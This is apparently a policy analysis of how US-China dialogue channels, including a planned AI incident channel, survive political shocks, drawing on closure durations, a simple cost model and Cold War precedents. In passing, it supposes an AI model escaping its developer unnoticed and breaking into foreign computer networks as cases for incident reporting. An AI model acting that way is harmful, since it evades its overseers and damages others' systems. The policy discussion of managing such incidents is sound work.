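Shattuck warned in August 2026 that the AI talks would be at "immense risk of suspension" if Washington acted in support of Taiwan, because China tends to cut what an American administration most wants. Nothing has tested his warning yet. Since the presidents set up the AI dialogue in September, the main shock has been about chips, and the arms package most likely to anger Beijing still needs Trump's approval.

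### How long the channels were closed

The restoration delay is the number of days from China's suspension of a channel to the agreement to reopen it or, on a stricter count, to the first meeting afterwards. Counting from the suspensions on 5 August 2022, the delay was 101 days for the climate talks, to the Bali summit, and 467 days for the three military channels, to the Woodside summit.

In the stricter count, each military channel is measured separately. The policy talks resumed after 521 days, if their first round opened on 8 January 2024. The maritime safety meetings resumed on 3 April 2024, after 607 days, though the gap between meetings was longer because the last one had been in December 2021, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). The theater commanders spoke after 766 days.

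Availability, a measure that engineers use for equipment, puts the delay in proportion to the period under study:

availability = days open ÷ total days

The period from 5 August 2022 to 31 December 2024 lasted 879 days. If the policy talks count as open from Woodside, they were closed for 467 of those days and open for 412, an availability of about 47 percent. If they count as open only from their first round, they were open for 358 days, or 41 percent.

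| Channel | Open from | Delay in days | Availability to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Agreement in Bali | 101 | 89% |
| Policy talks (DPCT) | Agreement at Woodside | 467 | 47% |
| Policy talks (DPCT) | First round, January 2024 | 521 | 41% |
| Maritime safety meetings (MMCA) | First meeting, April 2024 | 607 | 31% |
| Theater commanders talks | First call, September 2024 | 766 | 13% |

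These percentages depend heavily on the dates chosen. The period starts on the day China closed the channels, which lowers every score. Extending it to 30 November 2026 makes it 1,578 days long and raises the policy talks' score from 47 to 70 percent. The climate talks' score falls from 89 to 51 percent if they are counted as closed from Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The climate channel therefore looks far more reliable than the military one when measured to the end of 2024, but clearly less reliable when measured to November 2026.

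Availability also measures whether officials were allowed to talk, not whether they did. The policy talks were open every day of 2025, but officials met on only two of those days. The measure is almost useless for a telephone link, which can be open all year and still fail when somebody calls.

The table omits some suspensions. Nobody announced when cooperation on repatriation, legal assistance or transnational crime resumed, so those suspensions have no known end date. The arms-control talks had been on hold for 167 days at the end of 2024, with no agreement to reopen them. Averaging only the channels with a known reopening date would leave out some of the longest closures and make China look quicker to restore contact than it is.

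### What five shocks can show

The maritime safety meetings have the best record of any restored military channel. They continued after the arms sales of June and October 2024, the tariffs of 2025, the arms package of December 2025 and the chip rule of November 2026. To judge how much this record shows, suppose each shock had the same chance, p, of stopping the meetings, and that the outcome of one did not affect the next. The chance that the meetings would survive all five is then (1 − p)⁵.

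If each shock had a 25 percent chance of stopping the meetings, they would still survive all five about 24 percent of the time, so a fairly fragile channel could easily have produced this record by luck. The chance of five survivals falls to 5 percent only if each shock has about a 45 percent chance of stopping the meetings. The record is therefore good evidence that shocks of this kind stop the meetings less than half the time, but it shows little else. Even this overstates the evidence, because the Qingdao meeting was the first after both of the 2024 arms sales and so counts as two survivals.

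The timing of the summits also leaves almost no evidence of how the safety meetings would fare after a serious shock with no summit just past or about to happen. Of the five safety meetings held from November 2024 to November 2026, four took place within about three weeks of a meeting between the presidents. The exception, in April 2025, came before the tariffs peaked. The overlap with summits may be a coincidence, since the annual session usually falls late in the year, when international summits also cluster. During 2026 Trump and Xi met three times and planned a fourth meeting, so Beijing nearly always had a summit to protect.

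The cases support some narrower conclusions. An arms sale to Taiwan does not automatically close the military channels, and even the largest sale on record did not close them. Approval from the presidents does not guarantee that their ministers will meet. Austin did not get a meeting with his Chinese counterpart within days of the Lima summit. Diplomats can also resume contact after a serious dispute without a summit, as they did after the balloon incident.

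The shocks since Woodside are much weaker evidence of whether the channels would survive a severe crisis. None of them killed anyone, and none involved a visit to Taiwan by an American of Pelosi's rank. The long run of meetings since April 2024 may mean that the two militaries now value them enough to keep holding them through a crisis, or only that no crisis has been bad enough to stop them.

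## Whether a channel can be built to survive without the leaders

The military channels have stayed open since the Woodside summit, but they may be just as easy to close now as they were in August 2022. Shattuck bases his warning about the AI talks on similar reasoning, that cancelling cooperation hurts the United States more than China. Spelled out in full, the argument that the channels are fragile has three premises and a conclusion:

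1. Only the leaders can reopen a channel that one government has suspended.
2. Whoever can reopen a channel can also close it.
3. Closing a channel is a cheap way to protest when the other government values it more.
4. Therefore one of the leaders will sooner or later close it again.

Each of the argument's premises is partly true, but they don't fully support its conclusion that officials can do little to protect a channel because everything depends on what the two leaders want.

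### Who can open a channel, and who can close it

Governments can reopen a suspended channel without a summit. The United States and Russia had no high-level military dialogue from 2021, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, until February 2026. Senior officers then met in Abu Dhabi and agreed to restore it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026). The officers almost certainly had their presidents' permission. Leaders have to consent to reopening a channel, but they can do so without meeting. Xi chose not to give his consent that way for the US–China military channels in 2023.

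The second premise is true but understates the problem, because people below the leaders can also wreck a channel. American and Soviet naval officers had met every year since the early 1970s to review dangerous encounters between their ships. In March 1985, a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, protested by canceling the social events at that year's naval talks, and the Soviets stayed away. The annual meeting had always taken place on schedule until then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*.

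Weinberger had not consulted the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, and he overrode the Navy's protests. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* pointed out that he should have expected the Soviet reaction. One angry minister may be enough to stop a channel that two governments must agree to reopen.

### When a suspension is worth its cost

A simple model makes the third premise more exact. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose that a government suspends a channel when

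V > c × D

Here V is the value of the signal to the government that sends it, c is what that government loses with each day of silence, and D is the number of days it expects the channel to stay closed. V is higher when the other side badly wants the channel, because the protest then hurts more. The daily loss c is higher when the suspending government also benefits from the talks.

A predictable summit can make suspending a channel less damaging to Beijing by giving the suspension an end date. Suppose the signal is worth 100 points to Beijing and it loses half a point for each day of silence, so it breaks even at 200 days. In a closure of 467 days, the length of the military suspension, Beijing would lose about 234 points. But if the presidents are due to meet in 60 days and both governments expect to reopen the channel then, Beijing would lose only 30.

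China suspended the military channels in 2022, which in the model means that it either expected to reopen them much sooner than it did or put the daily loss from the closure below about 0.2 points. If Beijing thinks silence makes American forces more careful, that loss might even have been close to zero, and the length of the closure would hardly have mattered. China may also expect something in return for reopening, as Kardon argued, which would be a further gain.

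An upcoming summit can also discourage a suspension, because the other side might cancel the summit in response. If Beijing values the meeting at 400 points and sees a one-in-five chance of losing it, suspending the channel carries an expected loss of 80 points. Adding 30 points for the silence brings the total to 110, which is more than Beijing would gain from the suspension.

| Situation | Cost of silence | Risk to the summit | Total cost | Worth it for a signal of 100? |
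|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing expects a closure of 467 days | 234 | 0 | 234 | No |
| Summit in 60 days, not at risk | 30 | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| Summit in 60 days, with a one-in-five chance of losing it | 30 | 80 | 110 | No |
| Summit in 60 days, not at risk, but silence costs Beijing 2 points a day | 120 | 0 | 120 | No |

The third row resembles 2026, when Beijing nearly always had a valuable meeting with Trump to protect. In the second row, which is the dangerous one, the presidents are sure to see each other, perhaps at a multinational gathering both would attend anyway, but neither expects much from the meeting. A suspension then has a convenient end date and puts nothing important at risk.

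The fragility argument applies only to channels that at least one government can easily do without. The fourth row shows that a channel can be made less fragile by making it more useful to the side that might close it. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reach a similar view in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They worry that China would demand concessions for joining such a channel, and think the best safeguard is for both governments to see roughly equal risks, so that neither has a reason to use the channel as leverage.

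Some evidence suggests that shared interest can keep people talking. The Brookings Institution has long run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University. In *From Geneva* (2026), Brookings credits the dialogue's survival through periods of tension to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". But Brookings is describing its own project, and a government that wants to protest in public gains little by cancelling scholars' meetings.

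Official AI talks look more exposed. China seems to have treated the 2024 Geneva talks as a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship, somewhat like the climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialized channel for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A government that values a dialogue mainly as a sign of good relations loses little by stopping it when relations are bad. China may have become more concerned about AI itself since then, though. Elmgren and Koh point out that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a worry.

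### How the American and Soviet navies kept meeting

The naval talks that Weinberger disrupted were part of the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Like the channels reopened at Woodside, the agreement owed something to a summit, since the two sides signed it during President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow. After that, the navies largely ran it themselves.

Under the agreement, ships had to keep out of the other side's formations and could not simulate attacks on its vessels, among other rules. The two sides agreed to report incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies and meet every year to review how the agreement was working, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

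The arrangement faced a severe shock when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the USS Harlan County, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. The head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing it, and another admiral asked the Pentagon to approve a 90-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

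The Pentagon did not approve postponing the review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that a postponement might let the Soviets claim that Washington had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. He also argued that the review existed to deal with violations, so a series of them was a reason to hold it. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the usual lavish hospitality outside the capital. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts the episode and adds that Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

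Two features of the agreement helped in 1980. The date was already fixed, so the officers who wanted a delay had to ask permission and give reasons. Cifrino could also name something the United States would lose by staying away. Officials can build both features into a channel.

The reviews helped both navies. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

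In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage near the Crimean coast. At that summer's review a Soviet admiral called such operations needlessly provocative. His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that Washington back off. The following year the Soviet Union acknowledged the right, and the United States acknowledged that it no longer needed to demonstrate it so provocatively. *Incidents at Sea* (McKinney, 2019), a review of Winkler's book on the agreement, suggests a similar bargain for the South China Sea.

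If Chinese officers could win changes of this kind at the maritime safety meetings, Beijing would have more to lose by cancelling them. But Washington would find such changes hard to offer, because its patrols near China also reassure allies and a concession made to protect one meeting might encourage Beijing to threaten the next. Another weakness of the comparison is that it relies mostly on American accounts of Soviet motives. McKinney notes that Winkler used almost no Russian sources.

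The naval reviews have not been continuous either, with breaks of several years, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The two navies met in Moscow in June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. They skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The agreement has survived these gaps because the rules for crews and the contact through attachés do not depend on the meetings.

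The United States and China have a weaker version. Their 1998 agreement is formally on "Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its main purpose was consultation, so it did little once China cancelled the meetings. The rules for crews are in a separate memorandum.

### Missile notices after Russia suspended New START

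A binding legal deadline does not guarantee that a channel will keep meeting. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a commission to settle disputes, and its protocol required the commission to meet within 45 days of the requested date. In November 2022 Russia called off a session in Cairo the day before it was due to start, citing a decision "at the political level". It then refused to set a new date because of American policy on Ukraine. The State Department declared Russia noncompliant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, but the commission still did not meet.

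Russia suspended New START in February 2023. On 29 March, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Moscow had stopped all notifications under the treaty, including warnings of missile tests, according to Interfax's *All forms of New START notifications, including test launch warnings, suspended*. The next day he said that Russia would keep announcing missile tests under a separate 1988 agreement, which it had not suspended, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Proliferation News* (2023) reported.

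The notices most likely survived because they protect the country that sends them. If Russia launches a missile without warning, the Americans might mistake the test for an attack, and Russia would be the first to suffer. An inspection mostly benefits the inspectors, so refusing one is a better way to punish an opponent.

The 1988 agreement was also a separate document, so Russia could suspend New START for political effect and keep the notices without contradicting itself. Notice of some tests may still have been lost, since Ryabkov would not say whether the older agreement covered every test that New START did, according to The Independent.

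### Meetings on fixed dates

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose a standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents, modeled partly on the maritime safety meetings. They argue that the two governments can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information, set up procedures for reporting incidents and review them afterwards. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly call for "a habit of talking".

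A fixed date would especially help Chinese officials, who take a risk by proposing a meeting during a dispute. If the meeting is already on an approved calendar, somebody else has to propose cancelling it, as Hayward's staff had to in 1980.

The meetings would cost little, but neither government could treat a meeting as a favor any longer. Washington might have to receive Chinese officials days after an incident like the balloon, and members of Congress would object.

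The maritime safety meetings are also an imperfect model, since their yearly schedule did not protect them in 2022. If an annual meeting does not take place, the next one may be a year away. Holding several short technical sessions a year would shorten the wait, as would agreeing on a replacement date. But Russia's treatment of the 45-day rule suggests that a determined government would ignore a replacement date too.

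The only date on the AI dialogue's published calendar is November 2026, the same month as a summit. The two governments could schedule the 2027 sessions for months when the presidents are not due to meet, which would show fairly quickly whether officials turn up without a summit to prepare for.

### Duty officers with authority to reply

The defense telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. That may be tolerable for a planned conversation between ministers, but it is too slow when software is spreading through a network. Elmgren and Koh want an AI channel that reaches technical staff in China without going up the political chain first.

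One proposal is to model the American side of an AI channel on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the State Department office that exchanges arms-control messages with Moscow. A State Department official runs the center, with a military officer as deputy. The AI version could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models.

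Either government could provide staff, interpreters and secure equipment around the clock at little expense. The larger obstacle is that Xi would have to let a fairly junior official communicate with Americans before the leadership had decided on its response. Even an officer with written authority might be too frightened to use it, especially after the recent military purges. The silence on the telephone link in 2022 and 2023 appears to have been a political choice, which no duty officer could have overruled.

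Xi might more readily grant the officer narrower authority. The officer could acknowledge a message, ask technical questions from an approved list and pass the answers to engineers, but could not accept blame or discuss the wider dispute. That would be enough for Washington to know that somebody in Beijing had read its warning. Xi would risk very little by allowing this, though he may dislike delegating authority on principle.

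### Notices sent automatically

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes an agreement based on the 1971 US–Soviet accord on nuclear accidents, which also covered warnings of planned missile launches. Washington and Beijing would tell each other about AI incidents, and could also give notice of major training runs for new models and of new military systems that use AI. Ruhl suggests either creating a dedicated line or adding AI to the existing ones.

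Automatic notices let a government send a message during a quarrel without looking weak, because the rules require it. But those rules must be precise enough for a duty officer to apply. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) addresses this problem and cites the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents among its precedents.

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This definition would keep out trivial reports, but also a case like the imagined break-in at a Chinese port, if the model did no damage there. A test based on how an event would look to the other side would catch such cases, but officials would find it harder to apply.

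If the two governments notified each other of training runs, they would reveal secrets about how far their developers had advanced. They may also lack the information to share. When Ruhl wrote, an American executive order required companies to report large training runs. The order that Trump signed in June 2026 only encourages developers to let the government test their most capable models before release.

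AI notices would also be harder to check than missile notices. Satellites can detect a missile launch, so each side knows when the other has failed to announce one. But a model might escape and be caught again without anyone outside the company noticing, so a government could quietly stop reporting and the channel would still appear to be working.

Elmgren and Koh propose voluntary notices with no enforceable commitments. This would make it easier for Beijing and Washington to agree to the notices, but also to stop sending them.

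### A promise to leave crisis links alone

Shattuck wants the two governments to agree on a framework that rules out retaliatory suspensions of important talks. He thinks China should "delink" Taiwan from talks on nuclear risk and AI, so that the talks no longer depend on American conduct toward the island. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did something similar in the late 1980s, when he separated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles from a larger arms-control package, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to conclude it.

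A promise this broad would require China to give up a tool it has used for decades on the subject it cares about most. Shattuck himself thinks it may take "a true crisis" to change Beijing's position. He argues that linkage has often backfired, citing Lithuania, which found other markets after China punished it over Taiwan. But Washington, as he also notes, has no substitute for talks with Beijing about AI.

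China would give up much less if the promise covered only crisis links. But in 2022 China left American calls unanswered even though it never suspended the telephone link. The promise would be useful only if it required someone to answer within a stated time.

The two leaders could still break such a promise at any time, but its main value would be to the officials below them. A Chinese duty officer who answered an American message during a Taiwan crisis could point to a written instruction from Xi, which is better protection than a general phrase about the presidents' consensus.

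### Technical agencies as hosts

Several proposals would give the work to specialists. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between technical experts in government agencies to exchange information without bargaining over concessions. Elmgren and Koh would have the two foreign ministries lead the incident channel, supported by CAISI in the United States and the Cyberspace Administration in China, which regulates AI there. They prefer civilian hosts because they expect military institutions to be more sensitive to political shocks.

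The record only partly supports that preference. Five of the eight channels that China suspended in August 2022 were civilian, including the climate talks, whose experts had plenty to discuss. But the climate talks resumed a year before the military ones.

Specialists may also lack the authority to act on what they learn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap". CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot order a company to do anything, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. It is also vulnerable to politics. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations.

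No Chinese body has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models, and China's agencies compete with one another. Matt Sheehan, Huang and colleagues noted in 2023 that the Cyberspace Administration wrote most of the domestic rules, while the science ministry led China's delegation to Britain's AI summit. If Washington builds its channel around one agency, a rival agency may later take over the subject.

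Technical staff would probably have made the Geneva meeting more productive, but they could not have made a new administration continue the talks. The climate working group had technical ministries behind it and still lapsed when Trump returned. Asia Society therefore gives staffing too much weight when it blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on the use of diplomats and security officials who lacked technical capacity or authority over AI models.

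The channel may also have trouble covering the incidents most likely to need a quick warning, which are intrusions into computer networks. Asia Society expects the two sides to find it easier to discuss AI's use in making nuclear or biological weapons, which neither wants to spread, than its use in hacking, where each suspects the other.

### Building the AI incident channel

The AI incident channel is unfinished, so officials can still choose among these designs. Under Bessent's plan, each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

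His choice of subject suits a channel that has to survive a quarrel. A government whose own model has broken into foreign computers has a selfish reason to explain itself, just as Russia has a selfish reason to announce its missile tests. Elmgren and Koh would also cover criminals' misuse of AI and the theft of models. Warnings about these would be valuable, but they are closer to favors, which governments tend to stop doing when they are angry. It may be wiser to begin with each side's own models and add the rest once the channel works.

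The Russian case also supports keeping the channel separate from the AI dialogue. The presidents announced both together in September, and Elmgren and Koh would place the channel within or close to the dialogue, which is convenient for the officials who have to set it up. But suppose Trump approves the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan early in 2027 and Xi wants to show his anger. If the channel is part of the dialogue, suspending the dialogue will stop the warnings too. Giving the channel its own short agreement and staff would let Xi protest with little harm, by canceling a well-publicized meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng while the duty officers keep working.

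He might still order the duty officers to stop answering. A separate agreement cannot prevent that, but regular use would make the silence more noticeable and more harmful to Beijing. The two offices could exchange test messages every day and discuss minor technical cases every month. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* suggests starting with a working group for this kind of information sharing, which requires little of either side. If Chinese engineers came to rely on American warnings about faults in widely used software, Beijing would lose something from even a day of silence. At present it would lose almost nothing, because the channel has yet to carry a message.

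The next shock may come from a dispute unrelated to Taiwan. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said new American limits on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could all strain relations. Bessent and He would handle most of these disputes themselves, which is another reason to give the incident channel to officials who do not negotiate trade.

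Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Geneva talks did not outlast the president who had agreed to them. Elmgren and Koh want both governments to recognize the channel formally and provide for its renewal. If the agreement expired unless both sides renewed it, a new administration could end it by doing nothing, whereas if it continued until one side withdrew in writing, one government would have to decide to end it.
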